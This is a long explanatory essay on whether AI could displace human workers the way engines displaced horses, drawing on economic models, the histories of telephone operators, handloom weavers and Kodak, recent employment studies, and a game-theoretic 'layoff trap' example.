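Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that horses and engines were nearly perfect substitutes but that people and AI are not. His definition of perfect substitutes requires an AI system that does the work of ten software engineers to also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. If it does the work of a thousand engineers but only two economists, people can specialise in work like economics, where its advantage is smaller. He notes that even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes. Economists estimate the elasticity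 of substitution between them at just under 2, whereas it would be infinite for perfect substitutes.

But horses and tractors weren't perfect substitutes in this sense either. In the ploughing example, a tractor is worth five horses at one job and ten at the other. Real tractors were more uneven, since for years they could plough a field but not weed one. This delayed the horse's decline but didn't prevent it. Tabarrok acknowledges part of the difficulty. He says more AI will raise the physical amount a person can produce, but the goods people make may become so abundant that their price falls by more than each person's output rises. He explains what happened to horses in the same way.

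His better argument is that people, unlike horses, can use the new machines. Farmers could drive tractors, and they still make a living although food has become much cheaper. In the wage model this is growth in *H*, and if *H* grows fast enough, wages rise however good automation becomes.

Tabarrok also expects the accumulation of capital to raise wages, but the model's formula for the wage does not include the total amount of capital. Once automatic machines are worth building, owners put all additional capital into them, because giving it to workers would earn less. Capital raises wages only if owners still find it worthwhile to give it to workers. Albrecht, who is on the optimistic side, similarly says that teamwork does not justify a person's wage if the person and an AI system together produce only slightly more than the system alone.

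Workers' productivity could even fall. One commenter on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that a horse would be less useful in a modern city than it was in 1900, because the roads are now built for cars and supermarkets have nowhere to tie it up. Someone whose job is mostly talking to colleagues might also become less productive once nearly all those colleagues are AI systems.

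Tabarrok lists what would prove him wrong. In the worst case he describes, AI stops getting more intelligent while robotics advances quickly. Fairly expensive robots of roughly human ability would then take many jobs without adding much to technology or income. He also worries that people could spend most of their money on goods that only AI can make, such as status goods in virtual worlds. He considers both scenarios unlikely.

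### One skill or many

In *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, Horton argues that horses were replaced because they were specialised. They only provided physical force, so a better source of force was enough to replace them. Among people, he argues, such specialisation is typical of highly skilled workers. Low-skilled jobs usually mix physical, mental and emotional work, and someone who loses one such job is qualified for many others.

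Horton compares truck drivers with accountants. Drivers of light trucks earned about $16.40 an hour in the American figures he used. Many large occupations paid about the same and needed little training, so displaced drivers could spread out among them without pushing wages down much. Accountants earned about $36 an hour, and occupations with similar pay, such as nursing and software development, would have required them to retrain. Horton therefore thinks the accountants are the ones in the horses' position, which he finds somewhat reassuring because accountants tend to have savings.

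This account describes well what happens when a machine takes over one occupation, but it depends on neighbouring occupations staying open to the displaced workers. Horton's list of alternatives for truck drivers covers about 31 million jobs, of which about 11 million are office jobs: clerks, secretaries, receptionists, bookkeepers and customer service staff. Another 2.7 million are other driving jobs. An AI that could both drive a truck and answer a customer's email would remove many of these alternatives at the same time.

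An essay in the magazine Commonweal answers the point about specialisation more directly. Its author accepts that people can do far more than horses, but argues that a worker's range of skills matters only relative to the machine's. The analogy is that AI might eventually do almost everything people do, as engines eventually did almost everything horses had done.

People's versatility still delays their replacement, because a machine has to be able to do many more tasks to replace a person than to replace a horse, and people can learn new tasks in the meantime.

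### Where the savings get spent

Albrecht bases his argument on spending rather than skills. He argues that demand for human labour would vanish only if none of the money people spend paid for human work anywhere in the supply chain. AI could do many tasks without this happening. The price of a cup of coffee helps pay the barista, the roaster, the trucker and whoever made the truck. When AI makes some of these steps cheaper, customers have money left over, and they may spend it on something that still involves human work. He says horses had no equivalent source of demand.

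He has some evidence that people do. In 1929 most American consumer spending went on goods, and now about two-thirds goes on services, which pay a larger share of their value to workers. The industries that buy the most software relative to their size pay 67% of their value to labour, against 55% in those that buy the least. But this comparison may be weak evidence about general substitutes. Software was mostly a tool for office workers, so industries with many of them would buy a lot of it.

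Albrecht then tries to set a floor for the labour share. He supposes that AI removes human labour from 85% of the economy, and that the remaining 15% of spending goes to things like surgery, elder care and live performance, in which at least 30% of the value is human work. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the two percentages he assumed for spending and human work. If both were halved, the floor would be about 1.1%.

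Even a labour share of 4.5% would be a drastic change from the roughly 60% of American income that labour has long received. If output stayed the same, total pay would fall by more than 92%. Albrecht is right that pay can rise while labour's share shrinks, but in this case output would have to grow about 13-fold just to keep total pay level. That would take about 88 years at 3% annual growth or 27 years at 10%.

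He also defines the horse outcome too narrowly, as demand for human labour falling to zero. Demand for horse labour never fell to zero, since there are still racehorses and pony rides. Horses lost most of their work because it no longer covered their upkeep. Human wages could likewise fall below subsistence while people still bought plenty of human labour.

The economist Philip Trammell has looked harder at whether a taste for human services could keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he begins with a case in which it does. People get satisfaction from machine-made goods, *K*, and from human services, *L*, according to

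$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

In this example, human services can add at most 1 to a person's satisfaction, while goods can add up to 10. But people value extra goods less as they accumulate them, so someone with plenty of furniture would rather have a concert ticket than more furniture. The supply of human services, meanwhile, stays fixed. If each person gets one unit of human services and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to the buyer, labour receives 9% of spending when there is one unit of goods per person, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten.

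Trammell doubts that this will happen in practice. Other things will stay scarce too, such as beachfront land and historical artefacts. People may also never have enough weapons, lawsuits or advertising, because the aim of such spending is to have more than a rival. Human services also take time to enjoy. If AI entertainment becomes good enough, people could prefer it to an evening at the theatre, even with free tickets. Trammell remarks that some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and few people would return to slow, bumpy horses even if the ride were free.

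Imas reads the evidence more hopefully in *What will be scarce?*. He expects growth in a "relational sector" of work such as teaching, therapy and hospitality, where a person's presence is part of what the customer is buying. People want different things as they get richer, and he cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attributing over 75% of the historical shift between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

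In one of Imas's experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would be unable to buy it. In another, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human and 21% to one made by AI. Imas thinks buyers see AI art as something that could always be copied, however few copies exist.

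Trammell objects to predicting the future from what rich people buy today. As Imas quotes him, it would be like predicting how an American on $40,000 a year spends money by studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England. Another problem is that the sector data show that richer people want more services, but not whether they want humans to provide them, because until recently anyone who wanted more schooling or medical care had to pay people for it. The art experiment does separate the desire for a product from the desire for a human to make it, so it is better evidence, although a preference about art prints may not extend to accountancy.

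Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial, not that labour will keep its present share of income. He also limits the argument to rich countries, and thinks countries that depend on making commodities for them could do worse. So he and Trammell disagree mainly about how far labour's relative decline would go.

The model with two kinds of equipment predicts that wages fall, because workers lose the equipment that made them productive. Trammell is more hopeful. In the most straightforward account, he writes, wages rise even when machines can do everything people can, because people still gain from trading with them, just as Italians earn more than they would if Italy were the only country in the world. But trade may not protect people if they need something scarce that machines can put to better use, such as equipment, land, energy or a customer's time.

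### Steady progress and sudden equivalence

Jones is wrong that the number of American horses fell by 90% between 1930 and 1950. The population in 1950 was about 70% below its peak, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, so it can't have fallen by 90% from any earlier date. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that animal power on farms fell by 53% between 1930 and 1950. The number of farm horses and mules took from 1918 to 1960 to fall by almost 90%. Jones also writes that 93% of the 25 million horses alive in 1920 disappeared "not very long after", but farms alone still had about 3 million horses and mules in 1960, 88% below his starting figure.

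His description does fit city horses, whose numbers fell by almost 90% between 1910 and 1925.

His timeline also skips an important period. If engines date from 1700, the first 120 years end in 1820, long before 1930. Between 1820 and 1930, steam railways affected horses considerably, mostly by increasing demand for them.

The chess comparison has a similar problem. Jones says that computers gained 50 points a year on Elo, the standard rating scale for chess players, and that grandmasters went from winning 90% of games against them in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later. An expected score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 382 points, so going from 90% to 10% takes a swing of about 764 points. At 50 points a year, that would take about 15 years rather than ten, which is still quick compared with the 40 years of progress he describes.

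The general idea still holds after these corrections. Zhao, in *Step changes from steady progress*, explains it as the result of comparing an improving machine with a fixed reference, such as a human or a horse. While the machine is far behind, it loses nearly every time, and years of improvement make no visible difference. Once it is nearly equal, each further improvement changes many results. The wage model has a similar threshold. Until automatic machines earn more than equipment used by workers, nobody builds them, and improvements in *R* have no effect on wages. A long period in which workers seem unaffected is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

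But the fall after the threshold is crossed can be gradual. In the model, with growth of 2% and 10%, wages then fall by about 2% a year. On farms, machines came to match horses one job at a time, and owners kept the horses they had already paid for.

Jones's experience at Anthropic most resembles the loss of just one of those jobs. Claude took over most of the question-answering in six months. As with the railways, the total amount of work grew several times over, but this time Claude did all the extra work. Jones notes that answering questions was only part of his job, and the essay has no figures for the rest of it. He hopes that people will get the two decades that horses had (farm horses had about four), though he expects much less.

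## Occupations that vanished and the workers who held them

Machines constantly take over tasks, but they have rarely eliminated a whole occupation. The usual evidence comes from the economist James Bessen. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), he checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but he attributes only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator. Bessen considers this record a reason for optimism about AI, according to Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*.

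### What counts as an eliminated occupation

The rate at which automation eliminates occupations depends heavily on how automation is defined. Bessen distinguishes automation, in which a machine does the work, from obsolescence, in which a newer product makes the work unnecessary. Telegraph operators are his example of obsolescence, and boardinghouse keepers are an example of a third cause, falling demand. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, which credits the news site Quartz, reports five occupations lost to obsolete technology and 32 lost to falling demand.

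| Causes that count | Occupations eliminated | Share of 271 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 1 | 0.4% |
| Automation and obsolete technology | 6 | 2.2% |
| Automation, obsolete technology and falling demand | 38 | 14.0% |

For a question about AI, 2.2% is a better figure than 0.4% because it includes occupations that new technology made obsolete. New technology put telegraph operators out of work, just as a machine that sent telegrams by itself would have. The jobs that disappeared when cars replaced horses also count as obsolescence by Bessen's definition, and it would be odd to leave them out of a history of displacement. The 14% figure is probably too high, since it includes boardinghouse keepers, whom no machine replaced. Even 14% over 60 years is only about one occupation in 400 each year.

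All three figures count each occupation equally, regardless of how many people worked in it. Farming fell from 41% of American workers in 1900 to 2% in 2000, but it doesn't count as a vanished occupation because the census still lists it, whereas elevator operator does count. Census officials merge a category into a broader one when too few people are left in it, so an occupation can lose most of its workers long before it disappears from the list.

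Bessen argues that the count is low because nearly all automation in those 60 years was partial. Machines took over some of a job's tasks and made the product cheaper, and customers often bought so much more of it that employment rose. In the nineteenth century, machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew, so output must have grown more than 50-fold. More recently, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew by 2% a year from 2000 until Bessen wrote.

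Whether automation adds jobs depends on people wanting much more of the product. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen follows the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries and finds that automation first added jobs and later removed them, once customers had most of what they wanted. Someone who looked only at the first hundred years would have wrongly concluded that automation would keep adding jobs.

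The 2016 study also found that computers moved jobs from one occupation to another. Since 1980, an occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7% a year faster because of it. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers, which reduced the net gain to 0.45% a year. Typesetters, for instance, lost their work to graphic designers who had publishing software. Bessen's estimates are correlations, so they can't fully separate the effect of computers from other reasons some occupations grew.

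Forecasts of complete automation have a poor record. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working with machine-learning researchers, judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants and bank loan officers. Bessen noted that none had been completely automated three years later. He expected full automation to remain rare in the near future but allowed that new AI might eventually be capable of it.

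### Telephone operators

*Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) lists telephone operators, handloom weavers and bank tellers as stock examples in the debate about AI. Telephone operators are the best documented of the three. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women had this job. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so about one in seven such women born around 1900 did the work at some point. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, then the largest US employer, installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network, which let callers dial numbers themselves.

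Local telephone service changed from operators to mechanical switching city by city. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing to measure the effects of the change in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). They dated the changeovers from AT&T's archives and about 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which changed over by 1940. In those 261 cities, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%.

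To learn what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the next census, ten years later. Most had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online, and traced about 27,000 operators. They then compared these women with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not changed over.

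Telephone operators in cities that automated their telephone exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, which means about a third of those who would have stayed in the job had lost it. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all, or 7 points for those who had been over 25. Among the women who still worked, automation pushed about one in ten into a lower-paying occupation. These averages include the many women who would have left anyway, so the loss was larger for those who wanted a career as an operator.

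According to a 1933 Labor Department report, 18 of 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities were working for the telephone company again a year later, and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, often at lower pay. The other 27, about a third, apparently had no job.

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. Their employment rate barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9, and the lost operator jobs came to only 0.66 points, so the employment rate alone can't quite rule out that nothing replaced those jobs.

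The figures for particular occupations make that less likely. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 and in restaurant work by 0.8. Other shares had to rise to make up the difference, but if they had all risen in proportion, secretarial work would have gained less than 0.2 points and restaurant work less than 0.1. Secretaries earned about as much as operators. Restaurant work paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up in it.

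Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had never employed a secretary. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that some doctors and lawyers had already wanted stenographers but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. Cheaper telephone calls do not explain the new jobs, because AT&T usually raised its rates after a changeover. The adjustment also depended on a reasonably healthy economy. In the cities where the Great Depression began most severely, employment of young women did fall after the changeover.

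The number of operators in the national telephone industry fell only from 182,000 in 1930 to 153,000 in 1940, when 60% of AT&T's telephones had dials. But the share of operators aged 25 or under fell from 59% to 28% over the decade. The workforce was ageing because companies had nearly stopped hiring beginners, much as the average farm horse got older once breeders stopped raising foals.

### Why AT&T took so long

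The mechanical telephone switch dates from 1889, and AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. At a congressional hearing in 1940, a speaker warned that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". AT&T did not replace its last local operators, on an island off California, until 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that the main early obstacle to replacing AT&T's telephone operators with automatic switching was how much of the business depended on the switchboard. The company had built its prices, billing, accounting and customer service around human operators, and had to change them all before automatic switching was worthwhile. The usual obstacles don't explain the delay, because AT&T was rich and well managed, knew the technology and built its own equipment.

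After that, the size of each local market mattered. With 100 subscribers there are 4,950 possible pairs of callers, and with 10,000 there are about 50 million, so manual switching became extremely expensive in big cities. A few operators could easily handle a small town's calls, so mechanical switching did not pay there until the town grew or the equipment improved.

Other machines have been adopted slowly for different reasons. Automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Fox News reports that Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable in them.

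These delays are good evidence against forecasts that jobs will disappear as soon as AI can do them. They are much weaker evidence about where the process ends, since the operators' work was eventually automated almost everywhere. AI might also spread faster than the mechanical switch did. Some uses, such as detecting fraudulent payments, require few other changes to an existing business. AT&T had difficulty partly because the switch did only one task, so people had to reorganise everything around it. A general substitute for human labour could also do much of that reorganising.

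### Handloom weavers

Displaced telephone operators mostly left the occupation. British handloom weavers stayed in theirs, and their pay collapsed.

Automation at first helped handloom weavers. In the early eighteenth century it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 machines had cut that to 300. People still had to weave the cheap yarn by hand, because there was not yet a good machine for it. Weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners, and for about 20 years they earned well.

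*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Adjusted for prices with an index by the economic historian Robert Allen, it had more than halved by 1820, to about a quarter of its level in the best years before 1800. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers were also working longer, by most accounts up to 16 hours a day in the 1830s.

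The number of handloom weavers rose even as the trade was making them poor, from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and it was still about that high in the early 1830s. Some disliked the discipline of factory work, but most stayed because they had little other work to go to. Cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820 and paid them barely more than in 1806. A census of occupations would therefore have recorded hand-weaving as a growing trade throughout these years.

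The power loom explains only part of the fall in hand-weavers' pay. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, worked by 11,000 people, and the earliest were hardly faster than a handloom. The 56,000 hand-weavers who joined the trade after 1806 must have driven down pay as well. By 1833, though, Britain had at least 100,000 power looms, each several times as fast as a hand-weaver, so pay could not recover.

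Bessen found that weaving jobs increased, but his long series for textiles covers the United States. In Britain, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, power-loom weaving never employed nearly as many people as handloom weaving had at its peak.

Of the workers discussed here, the weavers came closest to wages below subsistence, and a machine that did a single task was enough to bring them that close. Real wages in Britain as a whole were roughly flat until the 1820s or 1830s. Even Mokyr and colleagues, who are optimistic about technology, accept that by many estimates the gains took longer than an average working lifetime to reach labourers. A weaver who was 30 in 1806 probably died before benefiting from them.

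### Does past job creation predict more of it?

No wave of mechanisation has left a large share of people permanently without work. Displaced workers, or at least their children, found other jobs, and new kinds of work kept appearing. People who think AI is unlikely to outcompete humans usually argue from this history that the same will happen again.

Tawil's figure that 60% of jobs in 2018 were new work comes from the economist David Autor and colleagues, who looked for new job titles in the government's dictionaries of occupations. As Feigenbaum and Gross point out, many new titles are specialised versions of old ones. "Medical stenographer", for example, was a new title for a stenographer who took notes for a doctor. The 60% therefore overstates how much of today's work would have been unfamiliar to someone in 1940. This may not matter much to a person looking for a job, since a specialised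 version of an old job is still paid work.

Cotton spinners rioted against machines in 1779, but weaving and other work soon absorbed the people who had lost their jobs. Many economists concluded that machinery would always be this painless, a view that failed within a generation. David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, wrote in 1817 that no new machine entirely replaces human labour, and told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for it. He then changed his mind, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book explaining why machines could harm workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress was probably the reason. Mokyr and colleagues see the chapter as less of a reversal, because Ricardo still expected demand for labour to rise eventually.

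In 1817, the record of displaced workers finding other work looked perfect to Ricardo because he was generalising from spinning, where a neighbouring trade happened to need people. The record of demand for horses looked even better in 1900, but a forecaster who assumed it would continue would have been right for about ten years and then badly wrong.

In both cases the forecaster needed to know why displaced workers had always found other work. Korinek and his fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz give much the same reason as Mokyr and colleagues, that earlier machines left people a wide range of other tasks. Ricardo recognized the importance of this by 1821, writing in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be "no demand for labor".

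The mechanical switches that replaced telephone operators could not type, take dictation or carry plates, so secretarial and restaurant work stayed open to young women. Software that could replace a switchboard operator today might also be able to type letters and take a doctor's notes. Restaurant work might last longer, because software could not serve lunch without a robot, but it paid less than secretarial work.

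The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a better argument for optimism than the historical record alone. They propose that automation encourages employers to invent new uses for labour because it leaves capable people available at lower wages. Feigenbaum and Gross think this is what happened after the changeovers. If they are right, reabsorption was more than luck, and there is some reason to expect it again. But the mechanism works only if people can do the new tasks more cheaply than machines can, at a wage they can live on. It gives good grounds for expecting recovery if AI does some of people's work, but the historical record contains no test of what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

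Acemoglu and Johnson note that automation tends to reduce labour's share of income even when it raises wages. Workers could therefore face a relative decline even at full employment.

### Jobs and AI in 2025 and 2026

The clearest sign of an effect so far is among young workers in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it, and were mostly in the number of jobs rather than in pay.

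The study's estimate has grown with each version, from 13% in August 2025 (Mousicos, *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*, 2025) to about 19% in the August 2026 revision (Quasa, *AI’s 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained*, 2026). Both figures compare employment in more and less exposed occupations, so a 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the more exposed ones had shrunk by about 11%.

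Mousicos's headline presents AI as the cause, but the 2026 revision describes the pattern without claiming a cause and finds no widespread displacement across the economy. The 2025 version controls for shocks to individual firms, and its result holds when technology companies are excluded. These checks weaken two rival explanations, but others remain possible, such as a general fall in demand for the kinds of work that happen to be exposed to AI.

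A second study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), did not find an effect on unemployment. It used government survey data for June to August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026.

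Both results can be right. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and works in a café instead is missing from the payroll figures for programmers but is not unemployed. Similarly, some young women who would otherwise have become telephone operators took worse-paid work in restaurants. Unemployment figures would not show that kind of loss as long as other jobs were available.

The comparison with the operators is limited because AT&T's machines hurt older incumbents most, whereas AI has so far mostly spared experienced workers. The payroll data fit two explanations for why AI has spared them. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, in which case experienced workers could be hurt later. Or experience may be worth more when AI does the routine work.

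Goldman Sachs's forecast that displacing 6–7% of jobs would add only about 0.6 percentage points to unemployment depends on displaced people finding work quickly. If adoption takes ten years and displacement is spread evenly, about 0.65% of workers would lose their jobs each year. To keep the extra unemployment near 0.6 points, they would have to find new jobs within about 11 months on average, unless some stopped looking. That average would be slightly optimistic for the 78 operators in the Labor Department's report, a third of whom apparently still had no job after a year. The unemployment forecast also doesn't cover what the new jobs would pay.

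## How often firms die, and what that implies for people

Companies disappear far more often than occupations do. At most 14% of the occupations in the 1950 US census had vanished by 2010. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) found that about half of the companies that join North American stock markets are gone within roughly ten years. But a company can disappear without much happening to the people in it, so this rate is less frightening for people facing a stronger competitor than it sounds.

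### The half-life of a listed company

Daepp and colleagues studied the sales reports of 26,561 publicly traded companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database, and as dead when it stopped. Nearly 6,900 were still alive at the end, so their full lifespans are unknown, and the estimated half-life (the time it takes half of a group to disappear) depends on how the calculation treats them. Leaving them out gives 7 years, which is too short because they include many of the longest-lived companies. Three methods that count them give 10.5, 10.8 and 11.9 years.

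A company's age made little difference to its risk of disappearing. A company that had been on the market for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one that had been there for ten. Companies were somewhat safer in their first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors. Some researchers had expected young companies to be the most fragile, because they have not yet built skills and relationships, while others had expected old companies to be, because they become slow to change.

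If the risk is constant and the half-life is ten years, the number of surviving companies halves five times in 50 years, leaving about 3%. This is probably too low. The curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to their full data leaves about 10% after 50 years. Their records miss many deaths before 1975, but the curve for the later period also flattens out, leaving 27% after 35 years, compared with 9% for a ten-year half-life. The constant-risk formula is least accurate for very old companies. By the researchers' calculation, not one of 100 million companies should reach 200 years, yet several in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries.

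Many of these deaths were not business failures either. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of them, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 43% fell into the vague categories "other" and "unlisted". If only bankruptcies and liquidations count as failures, a ten-year half-life becomes about 125 years. If everything in the vague categories counts too, it becomes about 20 years. So even for companies, the base rate varies about sixfold depending on what counts as failure.

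### Tractor makers in the 1920s

An industry can also lose its firms much more suddenly than a 60-year average shows. The United States had six tractor makers in 1905, 15 in 1910, 61 in 1915 and 186 in 1921, according to Olmstead and Rhode. About two-thirds of them left the business between 1921 and 1924. With a half-life of ten years, fewer than a fifth would have left in that time, though many of these firms were start-ups rather than listed companies.

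Farm incomes had collapsed after the First World War, and farmers stopped buying machinery. In January 1922, Henry Ford cut the price of his tractor by 37%. White notes that International Harvester was the only other large maker to match the cut, and those two firms sold plenty of tractors for the rest of the decade. Total production grew even as the number of companies fell, from 133,000 tractors built by 142 companies in 1918 to 229,000 built by 47 companies in 1929, according to Gas Engine Magazine's *AS I SAW IT Part VI*.

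A technology can therefore succeed even if most of the firms that sell it fail. Apart from Ford, the successful tractor makers had started out in farm equipment. Eight established manufacturers with a full range of farm implements raised their share of sales from 26% in 1921 to 96% in 1929. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that these firms could learn to build engines more easily than car makers could learn to serve farmers. Ford stopped making tractors in 1928, when it needed the production lines for a new car.

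### What became of Kodak

Kodak, an established maker of photographic film, lost its main business to digital photography. In 1982 it employed about 62,000 people in Rochester, New York, and accounted for half of the area's economic activity, according to the Stockholm research institute SEI. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, and by the end of 2016 it had about 1,600 employees left in Rochester.

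The Columbian reports that Kodak's plan for leaving bankruptcy cut about $4.1 billion of debt and gave shareholders nothing. Creditors got about 4 cents on the dollar, according to NPR's *Kodak Reinvents Itself As Judge Approves Bankruptcy Exit* (2013), and a group of mostly large financial institutions became the new owners.

Kodak's assets did better. Kodak sold its digital imaging patents for $525 million, and its British pension plan took over two of its businesses, with some 4,700 employees, as NDTV's *Kodak says it emerges from bankruptcy with tech focus* reports. Start-ups moved into the old factory site, and one founder told the public radio station WRVO (2013) that he needed less investment because the facilities were already there.

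The outcome for staff is less clear. Many former workers lost their retirement and health benefits. Some took their skills elsewhere. WRVO (2012) reported that former Kodak employees made up three-quarters of the Rochester staff at Intrinsiq Materials, a small company whose chief executive had spent 33 years at Kodak. The number of jobs in the Rochester area rose from 490,100 in 1990 to 524,300 in 1999 while Kodak declined, according to official figures in FRED's *All Employees*.

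But the recovery was weaker than the job count suggests. Rochester Beacon's *Kodak's long shadow* (2019) ranks the area fourth from the bottom among the country's 100 largest metropolitan areas for employment growth, and finds that its economy did not grow between 2007 and 2018, while the national economy grew by more than 16%. *Closure of the Kodak plant in Rochester, United States* (Atteridge and Strambo, 2021) found that the new jobs mainly benefited highly skilled workers, and that pay and job security had got worse.

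### Why humanity is not like a firm

If listed companies were the right reference class for humanity, humanity would have a 3% chance of lasting another 50 years. Hardly anyone would accept that estimate, and the Kodak case helps explain why. A firm is an arrangement for using people, skills and equipment together. When it stops being profitable, those people, skills and equipment become available to whoever can use them better. Investors expect some of their companies to fail, so they spread their money across many.

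People and assets can outlast a firm because there is an economy outside it. Kodak's engineers found work because other employers still needed engineers, and its buildings were useful to companies that didn't make film. If AI became a general substitute for human labour, a displaced worker's other possible employers would have the same reason not to hire, and humanity as a whole has no second economy to move to. Companies die often because their deaths do relatively little harm, since the people can go somewhere else. Company deaths therefore make displacement look more common and less harmful than it would be for humanity as a whole.

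### Competition against firms that keep people

Economists and sociologists who study populations of firms treat each firm as a unit of selection, which survives or disappears depending on how well it adapts to its market. If AI is cheaper than people, firms that keep their staff could be less likely to survive, whatever their managers prefer.

Suppose a bookkeeping job costs $100 when a person does it and $40 when AI does it equally well, and two firms both charge $110. One switches to AI and cuts its price to $70. The other can match that price and lose $30 on every job, or keep its price and lose its customers. Even a manager devoted to the staff can keep them only as long as someone is willing to cover the losses.

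This can happen without the firm going bankrupt. A buyer could acquire a firm that is still profitable with human staff, replace its staff and keep the savings. That matters because far more companies end in mergers than in bankruptcy. This kind of selection is also one of the pressures behind gradual disempowerment.

The argument is deduced from how markets work. The mortality data cannot confirm it because they don't show which companies kept people whom a machine could have replaced. The tractor shakeout does show that price competition can eliminate most of the firms in an industry within three years. Where competition is weak, managers have more freedom to keep workers. AT&T, which had few rivals, still had some human operators in 1978. Family firms and charities may also accept lower profits for the sake of their staff, as long as they have profits to give up.

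### The layoff trap

Workers are also customers, so if firms all replace their staff, they could lose sales. The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas call this the AI layoff trap. In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, the basic-income advocate Scott Santens accepts the mechanism but disputes what follows from it.

A numerical example shows how their 2026 model works. Ten equal firms each pay people $100 for a task that AI can do for $40. Laid-off workers recover 20% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend 90% of their income on the ten firms' products. Automating one task saves a firm $60 but reduces workers' income by $80 and their spending by $72. That lost spending is spread over all ten firms, so the firm that automated the task bears only $7.20 of it.

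The table gives the change in one firm's profit when each firm either automates one task or doesn't:

| | Other nine keep their staff | Other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | $0 | −$64.80 |
| This firm automates | +$52.80 | −$12.00 |

Whatever the others do, the firm is $52.80 better off if it automates. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up $12 worse off than if none had. The workers also lose most of their pay. Foreseeing this does not help, because a firm that holds back alone loses $64.80. A firm with the whole market to itself would bear the full $72, so it would keep its staff. With just two firms, each would bear only $36, so both would automate.

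In the fuller version of the model, each further task costs more to automate than the last. Let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the spending lost per task, *N* the number of firms and *k* a measure of how steeply the cost of automating rises. The share of tasks that each firm automates when it decides alone, and the share that would be best for all the firms together, are

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

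with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 as 1. With *k* at $100, the ten firms each automate 53% of their tasks, although they would make the most money by automating none. The gap grows with the number of firms, because each one then bears a smaller part of the loss it causes.

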